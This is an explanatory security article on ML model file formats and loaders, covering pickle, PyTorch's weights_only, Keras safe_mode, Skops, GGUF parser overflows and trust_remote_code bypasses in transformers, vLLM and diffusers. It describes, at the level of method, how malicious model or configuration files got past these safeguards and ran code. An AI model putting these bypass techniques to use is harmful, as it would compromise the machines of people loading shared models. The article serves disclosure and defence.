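Trail of Bits went further in 2024, calling restricted loaders "ineffective defenses" that determined attackers could get around. The later flaws support the claim that skilled attackers can bypass them. But PyTorch's loader stopped all 84 malicious models in the PickleBall study, including the 82 from Hugging Face, so it would have protected users from the attacks researchers had found there. An up-to-date restricted loader is therefore much safer than an unrestricted one, but it doesn't make every file safe to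 open.

### When running code counts as a vulnerability

By convention, pickle's basic ability to run code does not get a CVE, unlike PyTorch's 2025 and 2026 flaws. JFrog says this is because users should already know about it and "there is really nothing to fix".

PyTorch takes a similar position. Its *Security Policy* for version 2.6 says that "Pytorch models are programs" and that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. It recommends isolating such models from the rest of the computer, and says that PyTorch does not count the dangers described in this part of the policy as vulnerabilities.

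The same policy described `weights_only` as secure as far as the developers knew. This assurance makes the setting a security boundary, a limit that the maintainers commit to enforcing, so any way to bypass it counts as a vulnerability. The report behind CVE-2025-32434, published in the GitHub Advisory Database as *PyTorch*, makes this argument. It states that PyTorch's documentation described the setting as safe and that people used it for protection, but that an attacker could still run code.

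Some people connected with PyTorch did not expect the setting to matter so much. In *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a discussion on the project's developer forum, a user asks how to fix an old version and is told that the CVE matters only to people who load untrusted models, which they generally shouldn't do. The advice is cautious but hard to reconcile with the purpose of a restricted loader, since someone who loads only trusted files has much less need of one.

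The convention also barely covers programs that use pickle. The flaw that vLLM's developers tried to fix had its own identifier, CVE-2025-24357, although the underlying problem was an unrestricted call to `torch.load`. The security company Rapid7 lists a 2026 example, CVE-2026-31214, in a script that reduces the size of checkpoints. The script called `torch.load` without turning on `weights_only`. If the script left the setting out, PyTorch 2.6 or later would use the restricted loader, so whether the flaw exists would depend on the user's PyTorch version.

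Treating an application differently from the format it uses is reasonable, because Python's developers can't make pickle refuse to call functions without breaking it, while an application's developers can choose a safer loader. The application's users also may not know that it opens pickles. Still, the people who assign CVEs don't apply this distinction consistently, and many programs that load pickles the same way have no CVE.

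H2O, the machine learning platform whose import function could run hidden code, is a useful comparison because it is written in Java and doesn't use pickle. An H2O model file has a field for hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. H2O rebuilt this field with `ObjectInputStream`, Java's built-in tool for restoring saved objects. According to JFrog's *H2O Model Deserialization RCE* (2024), H2O let the file specify any class of object, with no allowlist.

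A saved Java object contains the name of a class and the values to put in its fields, not instructions to call a named function, as a pickle does. But some Java classes run their own code when a program rebuilds their objects. An attacker can arrange several such objects so that each one triggers the next, until the last runs a command. Security researchers call classes that can be used this way "gadgets". The attacker supplies only the arrangement of objects, because all the code that runs is already on the victim's machine.

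The H2O flaw received a CVE (CVE-2024-6960), with a severity of 7.5. One might have expected JFrog's convention to apply here too, because the danger of rebuilding Java objects from untrusted data was well known by 2024. One difference is that H2O had an obvious fix. A list of hyperparameters needs only a few simple types, so H2O could have rejected all others. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because PyTorch's restricted loader does much the same for pickle.

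User expectations seem to matter more. JFrog describes the threat from pickle as obvious, but says the danger in H2O comes from a different type of data. Somebody importing an H2O model had less reason to think that its list of settings could run a program. On this view, a CVE records a gap between what software does and what its users have been led to expect. An openly dangerous format can therefore have fewer CVEs than a safer one whose developers have promised more.

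A CVE didn't guarantee a fix for H2O either. JFrog's advisory offers no mitigation, and GitLab's entry lists all versions up to 3.46.0.4 as affected and says no solution is available.

### Why people still use pickle

Developers have had a safer option since September 2022, when Hugging Face released safetensors, a format that stores only weights. Many recent models use it. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based model files in 929 of them (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The most popular had 7.2 million downloads a month.

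Kellas and colleagues reported a higher figure, 44.9%, for March 2025. The four-fifths difference between the figures doesn't measure the change in pickle use over the year, because the two studies used different methods. The earlier study included every repository with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, however old, while Qin and colleagues looked only at new ones. The earlier study also identified formats by file extension alone, whereas Qin and colleagues ran further checks on files that Hugging Face's scanner hadn't classified. Together, the figures suggest that developers of new models use pickle much less, but that many people still download older models that contain it.

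Authors who convert a model to safetensors, a safer format, often leave the pickle version online for people whose software needs it. In March 2025, repositories offering both formats had 1.7 billion downloads a month, and those with only pickle had more than 400 million. The first figure doesn't show which version people loaded, but the pickle-only repositories, which included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models, offered no alternative.

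Developers also keep using pickle out of habit and convenience. PyTorch remains the main framework for developing models, and its saving function uses pickle by default. Pickle can save a whole model with one command. Safetensors stores tensors, so a developer whose model includes other Python objects has to save those separately and write code to reassemble the model. Kellas and colleagues also cite technical problems that can arise when developers convert models between formats.

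A model released in a safe format can gain a pickle file later. The companies that made Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 released the weights as safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found versions of each that other developers had trained further and published with an extra pickle file. That file recorded the settings used for the additional training, which aren't needed to run the model.

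## Formats and modes advertised as safe

Safetensors is one of several formats that developers recommend as safer than pickle. Other formats can store more than weights, and some of the libraries that open them have a safe mode. "Safe" means different things for formats and modes. JFrog calls a format safe if it doesn't inherently let code run when a program loads the file. This definition doesn't cover mistakes in the loading program or anything the model does when somebody runs it. In a safe mode, the loader should refuse code even if the format can carry it.

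### What the formats can describe

Digregorio and colleagues classify formats by whether they are code-based or data-based, and by whether a file holds a whole model or only its weights. The table applies both distinctions to eight formats. The last two rows extend the definitions to Safetensors and GGUF, which they left for future research. The final column shows what a loader can create from the file, which affects security more than either distinction.

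| Format | Code-based or data-based | What a file holds | What the loader can create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Code-based | A whole model or weights | Anything that Python functions on the machine can produce |
| .keras | Data-based, but can include Python code | A whole model | Keras layers, and custom classes and functions |
| HDF5 (Keras's older format) | Data-based, but can include Python code | A whole model or weights | The same as .keras, or arrays of numbers |
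| SavedModel | Data-based | A whole model | A graph of TensorFlow operations, some of which can read and write files |
| Skops | Data-based | A whole model | Trusted types of object, and others that the user approves |
| ONNX | Data-based | A whole model | A graph of predefined operators, which outside libraries can extend |
| Safetensors | Data-based | Weights | Arrays of numbers |
| GGUF | Data-based | Weights, settings and tokenizer | A model of a kind that the program already supports |

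SavedModel is the format of TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework. ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) lets developers move models between frameworks. GGUF is the format of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on a user's own computer. A GGUF file also carries a chat template, which formats each prompt. Some GGUF files have carried malware hidden after the last tensor, as Düzgün reported in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026).

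Loading a data-based file is much like loading a pickle if the file's model description can name Python functions. Digregorio and colleagues therefore argue that Keras and Skops files behave like code-based formats, even though both describe the model in JSON.

A format can hold a whole model without this flexibility if all the models share the same structure. XGBoost, a library for decision-tree models, saves them as JSON with no executable code, because the library itself supplies that structure. However, the JSON file omits some training settings, and XGBoost's documentation recommends pickle to people who need to keep them.

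Whether SavedModel counts as a safe format depends on the definition. JFrog discusses it among safe formats because loading a SavedModel does not inherently run code. But Digregorio and colleagues classify it as allowing arbitrary code execution by design, and TensorFlow's developers warn that it is insecure for untrusted models. Other researchers have shown that a model can use ordinary TensorFlow functions to access files and the network while it makes predictions. For someone who downloads a model to use it, this is hardly better than code that runs on loading.

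### Keras's safe mode

Keras is a library for building neural networks and is closely tied to TensorFlow. A .keras file is a zip archive that contains the weights and a file called `config.json`, which lists the model's layers and how they connect. Most layers are standard, but a Lambda layer lets developers insert their own Python function. Keras saves that function as compiled Python code inside the model, so a malicious Lambda layer can run an attacker's program. According to JFrog, Keras introduced `safe_mode` in version 2.13 to refuse Lambda layers. The setting is on by default.

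Digregorio and colleagues read the source code of Keras and Skops and found six previously undisclosed flaws, three in each. Each flaw let a malicious file run code when the library loaded it. The lack of earlier CVEs for `safe_mode` or the .keras format was only weak evidence that they were secure. In January 2025, Keras's developers had stopped a loading function from accepting pickles without publishing an advisory. Somebody had reported the problem to a bug bounty site almost a year earlier, and the site had apparently rejected the report.

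CVE-2025-1550 was a flaw in how Keras looked up the layers in `config.json`. Each entry names a Python module and an object inside it, normally a layer class. If the object was an ordinary function, Keras treated it as a layer without further checks. An attacker could therefore name a function that runs operating-system commands and supply its arguments through the connections between layers. The file didn't need a Lambda layer, so `safe_mode` didn't block it.

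Version 3.9 restricts these imports to a list of trusted modules, most of them Keras's own. The maintainers advised people who could not upgrade to load only models from trusted sources and archives created with Keras (reproduced in CIRCL's *ghsa-48g7-3x6r-xfhp*, 2025). The second condition is hard to check, because an attacker can create an archive with Keras and edit the configuration afterwards.

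The fix trusted whole modules, whereas PyTorch's restricted loader approves individual functions and types. Keras's own modules contain functions that download files, change settings and load other models, and a Lambda layer could refer to one of these by name without containing any code. Digregorio and colleagues used such functions to switch off safe mode from inside the file. As GitLab's *CVE-2025-9906* (2025) explains, an attacker could put that call first in the archive, so that safe mode was already off when Keras reached a later Lambda layer containing malicious code.

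JFrog independently reported that attackers could use Keras's functions to download files, a flaw tracked separately as CVE-2025-8747. In response, Keras's developers changed it to accept only objects of a type it is designed to save, and blocked several internal functions by name. GitLab lists 3.11.0 as the first version in which a file can't turn safe mode off.

CVE-2025-9905 was easier to exploit. Keras still opens models in HDF5, the format it used before .keras, and these models can also contain Lambda layers. The loading function accepted `safe_mode=True` for an HDF5 file but never passed the setting to the older code that loaded it, so Keras ran any code in the Lambda layers without warning.

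Keras's documentation did state that the setting applied only to the newer format. But according to the discoverer's report, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-36rr-ww3j-vrjv* (2025), none of the several security researchers the discoverer asked, all colleagues, expected Keras to ignore the setting, even after reading the documentation. The discoverer proposed that Keras stop with an error. Keras's developers went further, and since version 3.11.3 safe mode has applied the same restrictions to HDF5 files as to .keras files.

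Safe mode also has to cover whatever else a .keras file can contain or refer to. HiddenLayer bypassed it using a layer type that lets a Keras model include a PyTorch component. Keras stored that component as a pickle and loaded it without restrictions. The developers published a fix in August 2025. OSV's *CVE-2026-1462* (2026), published in April, describes a similar problem in version 3.13.0, where a .keras file could make Keras load a SavedModel of the attacker's choice. The attacker's code then ran when the user made a prediction with the model.

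Many users are slow to install fixes like these. Digregorio and colleagues counted Keras downloads from PyPI in the three weeks after version 3.9.0 was released in March 2025. People downloaded version 3.9.0 most often. Next came 2.15.0, with 1.1 million downloads, and 2.13.1, with 900,000, both of which dated from 2023. No other 3.x release reached 500,000. Three weeks of downloads are only a rough guide to which versions people were running.

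### Skops and its trusted types

Skops, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022 as an alternative to pickle, is a library for sharing scikit-learn models. Its documentation describes its method as "secure persistence" but warns that the software is still in development and may have unresolved security problems. A Skops file describes the model as a tree of objects. Before loading the file, the user can list every type in it that Skops doesn't trust by default, review the list, and approve the types the model needs. Skops won't load a file that contains an untrusted type the user hasn't approved.

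This works only if the names on the list match what the loader will use, and in CVE-2025-54412 they didn't. Some entries in a Skops file call functions from Python's `operator` module. Most of these functions perform simple operations such as addition, but one can call any other function. Each entry gives the module and the function in separate fields. The check joined the two fields and compared the result with the trusted and approved types, but the loader ignored the module field and always took the function from `operator`.

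An attacker could therefore write the name of a scikit-learn module in the first field. A user who approved what looked like part of an ordinary model would then let the file call something else. GitLab's *CVE-2025-54412* (2025) notes that an attacker could do this with "minimal and misleading trusted types". OSV's *CVE-2025-54412* (2025) lists versions up to 0.11.0 as affected. Version 0.12.0 requires the module field to contain `operator`, so the user sees the function that the loader will call.

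The same release fixes CVE-2025-54413, another mismatch between what Skops checked and what it used. Skops checked the type named in an entry but not which part of the object the entry would fetch. An attacker could chain such entries to get from a harmless object to Python's internal functions, including those that execute text as code. Skops now checks that the named type is the object's real type, and includes the part it will fetch in the list for review.

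The remaining flaw, CVE-2025-54886, was in a function that loads a model to prepare its documentation page. Real Skops files are zip archives. If the file wasn't one, the function switched without warning to joblib, a loader based on pickle. A pickle file with the extension `.skops` triggered this switch. Version 0.13.0 uses joblib only if the user explicitly permits it.

With these repairs, the user gets an accurate list. It can still be hard to decide whether an unfamiliar type is dangerous, particularly for someone who chose Skops to avoid security problems.

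### Models that write files

The TorchScript attack on PyTorch's `weights_only` setting let a model overwrite files of the attacker's choice. JFrog notes that an attacker could also use it to fill system files with useless data and stop the machine from working. PyTorch fixed this by refusing TorchScript files when `weights_only` is on, so people who use the setting can't load a format that some of them may need.

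JFrog also found a flaw in MLeap, a library for running models from several frameworks in one portable format. MLeap accepts a SavedModel in a zip archive and unpacks it when the user first runs the model. File names in a zip archive can include paths, and MLeap wrote the files without checking that these paths stayed inside the intended folder. As with the Weave flaw, an attacker could leave the folder by putting two dots in a path, but here the attacker could overwrite files instead of reading them. Overwriting a file that the machine later executes may lead to arbitrary code execution.

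This MLeap flaw is CVE-2023-5245. The standard fix is to work out where each file would be written and reject any that would fall outside the intended folder. JFrog's account lists no version of MLeap with this fix.

The attack takes place while MLeap unpacks the archive, so the model inside could be harmless. Restricting what models can do would stop the TorchScript attack but not this one.

### Memory errors in GGUF parsers

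Even a file that contains only numbers and text can be dangerous if the loader handles it unsafely. llama.cpp is written in C and C++, languages that let a program write outside the memory it has reserved. According to the description of SecWest's conference talk *AI Security at Scale*, sizes and positions in a model file determine how much memory the program reserves and where it writes, and numbers that are each acceptable alone can together make it write in the wrong place.

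NVD's *CVE-2026-27940 Detail* (2026), published in March, describes an example in the llama.cpp function that opens GGUF files:

1. llama.cpp calculates how much memory it needs from sizes given in the file.
2. A malicious file gives sizes whose total is too large for the computer to store in the space set aside for it. The total wraps round to a small number, much as a car's odometer returns to zero. Programmers call this an integer overflow.
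3. llama.cpp reserves the small amount of memory.
4. It then reads the data from the file and writes at least 528 bytes past the end of the reserved memory. The attacker controls what those bytes contain.

As with the memory flaw in PyTorch's restricted loader, the result may be a crash or arbitrary code execution. The llama.cpp developers fixed this overflow in build b8146, eight months after OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) recorded a similar one in the same function. They had fixed the earlier overflow but overlooked other calculations with the same weakness.

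Willison, in *GGML GGUF File Format Vulnerabilities*, quotes the researcher Neil Archibald, who found that the library behind llama.cpp did not check its input files enough. The developers received that report on January 23, 2024 and released patches six days later. In August 2026, Tokarev and Itach described ten more llama.cpp vulnerabilities in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*. They could not complete the disclosure process with the maintainers, and five of the ten were still unresolved when they checked on June 1.

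These flaws are serious, but GGUF is still less dangerous than pickle. To exploit a memory error, an attacker needs a victim running an affected version of the program, and often has to get past the operating system's protections against such attacks. Users can also remove a known memory error by updating llama.cpp, but pickle remains unsafe even in an updated version of Python.

### The argument that models are code

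Google's open-source security team handles vulnerability reports for projects connected with the company, including Keras. When Digregorio and colleagues reported that Keras ignored `safe_mode` for HDF5 files, the team marked the report "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". It had stopped treating the setting as a security boundary after an earlier report of a file that switched safe mode off. The team gave its reason in a private exchange: "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code—models are code."

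The team's remarks were brief. Set out in full, with the help of the flaws that prompted them, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Developers want to save any model they can write in Python, including models with custom layers and functions.
2. A file that can restore any such model must be able to tell the loader which functions to call.
3. No check in Python can reliably separate harmless calls from harmful ones, because an attacker can combine functions that look harmless.
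4. Whoever writes the file can therefore make the loader run a program of their choice.
5. Maintainers should not promise to enforce a limit that they can't enforce.

The Keras and Skops flaws fit the second premise well, since both libraries turn names in a JSON file into working Python objects. They also give some support to the third, because after Keras restricted which functions a file could name, researchers found a harmful use for the functions that remained.

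But repeated failures in one library don't prove that every check will fail. Keras began with a broad list of trusted modules, and a shorter list of individual functions would have given attackers fewer functions to exploit. PyTorch's developers took that approach with `weights_only` and have treated bypasses as vulnerabilities. Their loader has had flaws too, so the task is indeed difficult. The Google team went further, writing that a truly safe mode for this in Python "isn't really possible".

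Safetensors stores arrays of numbers rather than trying to save every model a developer can write, and a file has no place to name a function for the loader to call. The user must therefore get the code that applies the weights separately. If that code comes from an established library, the user is trusting the library's maintainers, as with any other package. If it comes from the same stranger as the weights, the file format makes little difference because the user is still running a stranger's code.

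ONNX is a harder case because an ONNX file describes the model's whole calculation, so it is in a sense a program, written in a very limited language. The standard operators do things like multiply arrays, and none of them runs an operating-system command. Digregorio and colleagues consider arbitrary code execution through ONNX unlikely, and scikit-learn's documentation calls ONNX the "most secure solution" for saving a model.

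Many kinds of scikit-learn model can't be converted to ONNX, and scikit-learn recommends the format only for making predictions, not for further training. Outside libraries can also add operators to ONNX, so a user who installs such a library to open a model has to trust it as well.

So the slogan is accurate for formats that can restore arbitrary Python objects, whether those objects are stored as pickle or JSON. Applying it to all models obscures the difference between a file that can reference any function on the machine and one that can only supply numbers. Digregorio and colleagues' conclusion that users must treat shared models as code is also broader than their evidence, since they didn't examine Safetensors.

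JFrog similarly goes beyond its evidence when it advises people never to load untrusted models, "even from Safetensors or other seemingly safe formats". Its two examples of flaws in safe formats involved TorchScript and a zipped SavedModel. They show that a loader can have flaws whatever the format, which is a good reason to keep loaders up to date and to isolate them. But neither example is evidence that Safetensors is as dangerous as the formats it replaced.

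The Keras team took a different view from Google's security team on the fifth premise, which is about what maintainers should promise. The security team had declined to treat the flaw as a vulnerability, but had said that it did not speak for Keras and suggested raising the matter there. The Keras team accepted that the ignored setting was a problem and extended safe mode to HDF5. Google, which assigns CVE identifiers for its projects, then issued one for the flaw.

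Both responses have merit. A setting that stops the simplest attacks is worth fixing even if a skilled attacker may get around it, and Keras's fix protects people who will never read a security policy. The Google team was more candid about how much the setting can achieve. Its position would be easier to accept if the setting had a different name, and the team itself conceded that `safe_mode` was "maybe a poor name".

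### What users think the settings do

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed people who work with machine learning to find out how such settings affect their confidence. Sixty-two people completed the survey, and the results cover only the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Thirty-three gave machine learning or AI as their main field and nine gave cybersecurity. The researchers didn't tell participants that the survey was about security.

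Participants saw short Python scripts that loaded a shared model, and rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running each one. They also gave reasons for any discomfort, such as bias in the data, ethical concerns or security risks.

| | Keras, `safe_mode` off | Keras, `safe_mode` on | PyTorch, `weights_only` off | PyTorch, `weights_only` on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average comfort (out of 10) | 4.5 | 7.8 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
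| Participants worried about arbitrary code execution | 44 (83%) | 8 (15.1%) | 28 (52.8%) | 13 (24.5%) |

Both increases in comfort were statistically significant, and the one for Keras was much larger. With `safe_mode` on, four of the nine security specialists still worried about code execution, compared with four of the other 44 participants. Many people were also fairly relaxed about PyTorch with `weights_only` off, although that setting allows unrestricted pickle loading. In a separate question, 39 of the 53 participants said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with built-in security scanning.

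Digregorio and colleagues suggest that the names of the settings may explain part of the difference between Keras and PyTorch. "Safe" is an explicit promise, while "weights only" describes what the file contains. But the scripts also differed in other ways. Participants learned that the PyTorch script with `weights_only` on required them to get the model's code separately, perhaps from somebody else, a sensible reason for caution. To isolate the effect of the name, the researchers would have needed to show the same setting under different names.

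Some increase in comfort was also justified, because `safe_mode` does block ordinary malicious Lambda layers. More worryingly, over 90% of the participants from outside cybersecurity no longer regarded code execution as a concern at all.

The researchers recruited a small sample through social media and direct contact with professionals, so they describe the findings as indicative and not representative of the field. They also relied on questionnaire answers about a script, and someone who gives a comfort rating of 4 may still load the model if they need it for work.

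## Permission flags and configuration files that load code

Settings such as `safe_mode` and `weights_only` limit what a model file can make the loader do. The `trust_remote_code` flag lets the user decide whether to run the separate Python files that some authors publish with the weights.

### What the flag permits

A model with a new architecture often needs its author's code, as DeepSeek-R1 does. The model's configuration file names a class and the Python file that defines it. When the `trust_remote_code` flag is on, transformers downloads that file and imports it, which runs its code. Siddiq and colleagues point out that the code then has all the user's permissions, whatever its intended purpose.

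The flag is off by default. Diffusers is Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and sound. If a repository needs its own code and the flag is off, diffusers should stop loading and show an error message that names the file, links to it and explains how to allow it (Zaban and Shani, *FaceHugger*, 2026). A model should therefore load using only the library's own code or not load at all. vLLM has the same flag, and its documentation presents it as a "safety boundary", according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026).

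In its security policy for transformers, Hugging Face tells people who turn the flag on to check the model's code every time and recommends pinning a revision. Pinning means naming the exact version of the repository to download, so that the author's later changes have no effect.

### How common remote code is

Siddiq and colleagues measured how many models carry such code, using data on every repository on Hugging Face, the Chinese hubs ModelScope and OpenCSG, and two small collections, PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab. They counted everything on OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library. On the other four, they counted a repository if its author tagged it as containing custom code or if it held a Python file with one of the names that loaders look for.

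On Hugging Face, 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories (1.74%) met these criteria, compared with 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope. Including the 42 repositories in the two small collections, all of which use custom code, the total is about 46,000. One of the file names, `__init__.py`, is common in ordinary Python packages, so the total may include some models that load without custom code. The study counted repositories rather than downloads, so it doesn't show how often users have to decide about the flag.

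Authors on Hugging Face created a few dozen of these repositories a month in late 2022. The monthly figure peaked at 4,898 in April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 and Alibaba released Qwen 3, and had fallen to 1,258 by August 2025. Siddiq and colleagues attribute the peak to people publishing adapted versions of the new models.

The researchers then looked for security problems in the code. The repositories contained 128,487 Python files, but many were leftovers or separate tools that never run while a model loads. The researchers traced function calls from the files that a loader opens and kept the 67,009 files that loading could reach. They ran four analysis tools on these files without executing the code. The table gives the results for Hugging Face.

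| Tool | What it looks for | Repositories flagged | Most common findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Insecure habits in Python code | 2,824 (7.70%) | `assert` statements (78% of findings) |
| Semgrep | Code that matches known risky patterns | 1,691 (4.60%) | NumPy inside PyTorch code (42%), pickle (34%) |
| CodeQL | Weaknesses in how data moves through a program | 1,894 (5.16%) | Comparisons that might reveal a secret through their timing (98%) |
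| YARA | Signatures of malware and of file types | 2,562 (6.98%) | A file format for 3D graphics (83%) |

Most of these findings are minor. An `assert` statement stops a program if a condition is false, which hardly endangers the person loading the model. Bandit's next largest category was hard-coded passwords, at 11%, but many of those are probably false alarms, because Bandit looks for variables with names like "password" or "token", and in language-model code a "token" is a piece of text. The same confusion may explain many of CodeQL's findings.

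The pickle findings are more serious, as are 494 uses of `eval`, a Python function that runs text as code. But a user who has turned the flag on has already let the author run any code. Careless code adds a risk from third parties, such as someone who can supply the text passed to `eval`.

Siddiq and colleagues found no clear evidence of malware. Apart from the graphics format, most YARA matches were references to virtual machines, which malware sometimes checks for but legitimate programs also mention. This is only modestly reassuring, because signatures are designed to detect known malware and a new attack might not match any.

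As of October 2025, none of the five hubs isolated custom code while it loaded. ModelScope warned users only after the download, while PyTorch Hub asked them to confirm that they trusted the repository. OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed every addition, which is feasible for 16 repositories but not for 36,697.

### A setting that fetched a kernel

For about six months, the flag's promise did not hold in transformers. Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise* explains the flaw, CVE-2026-4372, which involved code for attention, the calculation that relates each piece of a text to the others. Attention is slow, so programmers write kernels, small compiled programs that speed it up on particular graphics chips. Since March 2025, transformers has been able to download kernels from the Hugging Face Hub. An attacker could exploit this feature through a model's configuration file:

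1. When transformers read the file, it copied every entry into its own settings, whatever the entry's name.
2. One internal setting chose the attention code. The developers meant only the library to change it, but because of the first step, a downloaded file could change it too.
3. If the setting contained two words separated by a slash, transformers treated it as the name of a kernel repository on the Hub.
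4. Transformers downloaded the kernel as a Python package and imported it. It did not check the remote-code flag, so the attacker's code ran even when the flag was off.

The kernel could be in a different repository from the model. A user who checked the model's files would have found no Python code, only an unfamiliar line in a long list of settings.

The developers had anticipated part of the problem. Transformers removed the internal setting whenever it saved a configuration, and replaced the public version of the setting with the user's own choice when it loaded one. But a downloaded file could still supply the internal version.

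According to Pluto Security, the flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, but only for users who had installed the optional kernels package. Many users with GPUs had this package because the command that installs all of the library's optional packages includes it.

Transformers 5.3.0, released on March 4, 2026, made two changes. It ignores the internal attention setting, and a similar one, when they appear in a downloaded configuration. It also requires the remote-code flag for any kernel from outside an official Hugging Face collection. Pluto Security criticises the first change because it is a denylist, so the developers have to anticipate every dangerous setting. The second change is stronger because even if an attacker finds another way to specify a kernel, the loader still won't import it without the user's permission.

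Malicious configuration files are hard to find automatically. In *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025) searched 150,000 Hugging Face repositories for configurations with suspicious entries. Simple rules flagged 13,091 repositories for references to files, 1,324 for web addresses and 35,761 for naming a different repository. Naming a different repository is often innocent, since an adapted model's configuration may keep the original model's name.

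The researchers had language models analyse 1,000 of the flagged repositories together with their instructions for users, then checked the results by hand. Only two still looked risky. Both referred to unknown repositories, and one belonged to an account called HuggingWorm, which sounds more like a researcher's demonstration than an attack. The study is therefore better evidence about false alarms than about how common such attacks are. Its rules would probably have missed the kernel flaw, because they matched words such as "file" and "url", web addresses and file paths, but not a short repository name in an attention setting.

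### Configurations that overrode the user

Transformers had another flaw of this kind in its support for LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. LightGlue uses a second model to find the points, so its configuration contains a nested configuration for that model. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), the outer file could include its own value for `trust_remote_code`, which Transformers used when loading the nested configuration. An attacker could therefore run code through the inner model even when the user had refused to trust remote code.

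OSV lists only version 5.2.0 as affected. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5241* gives a wider range, from 4.53.0, which introduced LightGlue, until the fix in 5.5.0. If Red Hat is right, anyone who upgraded to 5.3.0 because of the kernel flaw was still exposed to this one.

vLLM's developers had to repair their version of the flag three times. In CVE-2025-66448, a model's configuration could direct vLLM to code in a second repository, and vLLM ran it without checking the flag. The developers fixed the function that loaded configurations. But a different part of vLLM also used the configuration to find Python classes, and OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026) reports that it too ignored the flag. The attacker's code ran while the server was starting, before it had accepted any requests. Version 0.14.0 fixed this.

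The third flaw, CVE-2026-27893, remained after both fixes. OSV's *GHSA-7972-pg2x-xr59* (2026) traces it to the files that support two models. These files passed `trust_remote_code=True` when they loaded a component of the model, whatever the user had chosen. The override was in vLLM's own code, but an attacker could exploit it by publishing a suitable model. Version 0.18.0 uses the user's setting.

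### Checking one thing and loading another

Zaban and Shani, of the security firm Zafran, found a more general weakness in diffusers. The library loads a model in two stages. The first downloads the files, and the second reads the saved copy, determines which pipeline to use and imports its code. A pipeline is the code that coordinates a model's components, such as those that process the prompt and produce the picture. Diffusers checked the remote-code flag in the first stage but ran the code in the second. An attacker could bypass the check by making the second stage find code that the first had missed.

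Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The table shows five ways the two stages could differ. Zaban and Shani reported the first two, and OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026) describes the other three, which share one identifier.

| Flaw | What diffusers checked | What it then ran |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-44827 | Whether the user or the configuration had asked for a custom pipeline | A file that the loader found by mistake when nobody had asked for one |
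| CVE-2026-45804 | The configuration as it was at the first download request | Code named in a configuration that the attacker had changed before the second request |
| CVE-2026-44513, pipeline in another repository | The list of files in the model's repository | Code from the other repository |
| CVE-2026-44513, model on disk and pipeline on the Hub | Nothing, because diffusers skipped the download stage | Code from the Hub |
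| CVE-2026-44513, model on disk with custom components | Nothing, for the same reason | Code saved with the model |

CVE-2026-44827 came from a small mistake in handling `None`, Python's value for "nothing chosen". The loader converted `None` to text and looked for a Python file of that name, so a repository that contained one could run code. The first-stage check handled `None` correctly, so it did not require the user's permission. The attacker's file could also supply a normal pipeline, so the model would work as the user expected.

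CVE-2026-45804 depends on timing. Diffusers fetched the configuration in one request and the remaining files in another, and each request used the newest version of the repository. In Zafran's tests, the attacker had about 0.3 seconds to change the repository between the two requests, which makes this a poor way to attack a particular person. But someone who controlled a popular repository could catch a small share of the people downloading it by repeatedly switching the configuration back and forth. The attack didn't work if the victim already had all the files in the local cache.

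Version 0.38.0 of diffusers moved the check into the function that fetches all custom code, whether from the Hub, a local folder or a mirror of community pipelines. The developers could have fixed each case separately, but the vLLM repairs suggest that might not have worked well. The library now has to call this function before importing a custom file, however the file was chosen. The check also applies to the file that diffusers is about to run, so the gap between the two stages no longer matters.

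Zaban and Shani found a related problem in transformers that affects people who have turned the flag on. The library records which version of the repository the configuration came from, but some of its functions ignore this when they fetch the code. If the author changes the code in between, transformers prints a warning but still runs the newer version. Users who haven't pinned a revision might therefore run different code from what they read and approved. Hugging Face has acknowledged the report.

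CERT/CC, a US organisation that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, describes another case in which transformers checked the flag too late (CVE-2026-80047). Some repositories include a Python file that changes how a model generates text. From version 4.57.0 to 5.16.1, transformers saved this file to the user's disk before asking for permission. If the user refused, the code didn't run, but the file stayed in the cache. Version 5.17.0 asks before saving the file.

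CERT/CC warns that a later load might run the leftover file. Hugging Face disagrees, because the file's location includes a 40-character identifier of the exact repository version it came from, so a different model can't load it by accident. It has invited the person who reported the flaw to demonstrate otherwise. Hugging Face's explanation is convincing for models from the Hub, and it makes this flaw much less serious than those in diffusers.

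### Metadata that names a function

Some libraries let a downloaded file choose which code runs and have no permission flag to control this. In January 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described three examples: NVIDIA's NeMo, a framework for building AI models; Salesforce's Uni2TS, a library for forecasting trends from past data; and FlexTok, an image-processing library from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL.

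All three used Hydra, a configuration library maintained by Meta. Its `instantiate` function takes the name of a class and some arguments and builds an object from them. The developers stored these names and arguments in the model's metadata, the descriptive information stored with the weights, so that their libraries could rebuild the right components. But `instantiate` also accepts the name of any Python function and calls it. An attacker who edited the metadata could therefore make the library call a harmful function with arguments of their choice, much as with a pickle.

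The libraries stored the metadata in different places. A NeMo model is an archive that contains the weights and a settings file, and NeMo passed those settings to Hydra without checking them. Unit 42 thinks this flaw dates from 2020 or earlier. Uni2TS stored the weights in safetensors format and the settings in a separate configuration file.

FlexTok could read its settings from the safetensors file, which can hold short pieces of text as well as arrays of numbers. The safetensors library does nothing with this text, but FlexTok converted it into a list of settings and sent it to Hydra. A user who had chosen safetensors to avoid running a stranger's code could therefore still run it.

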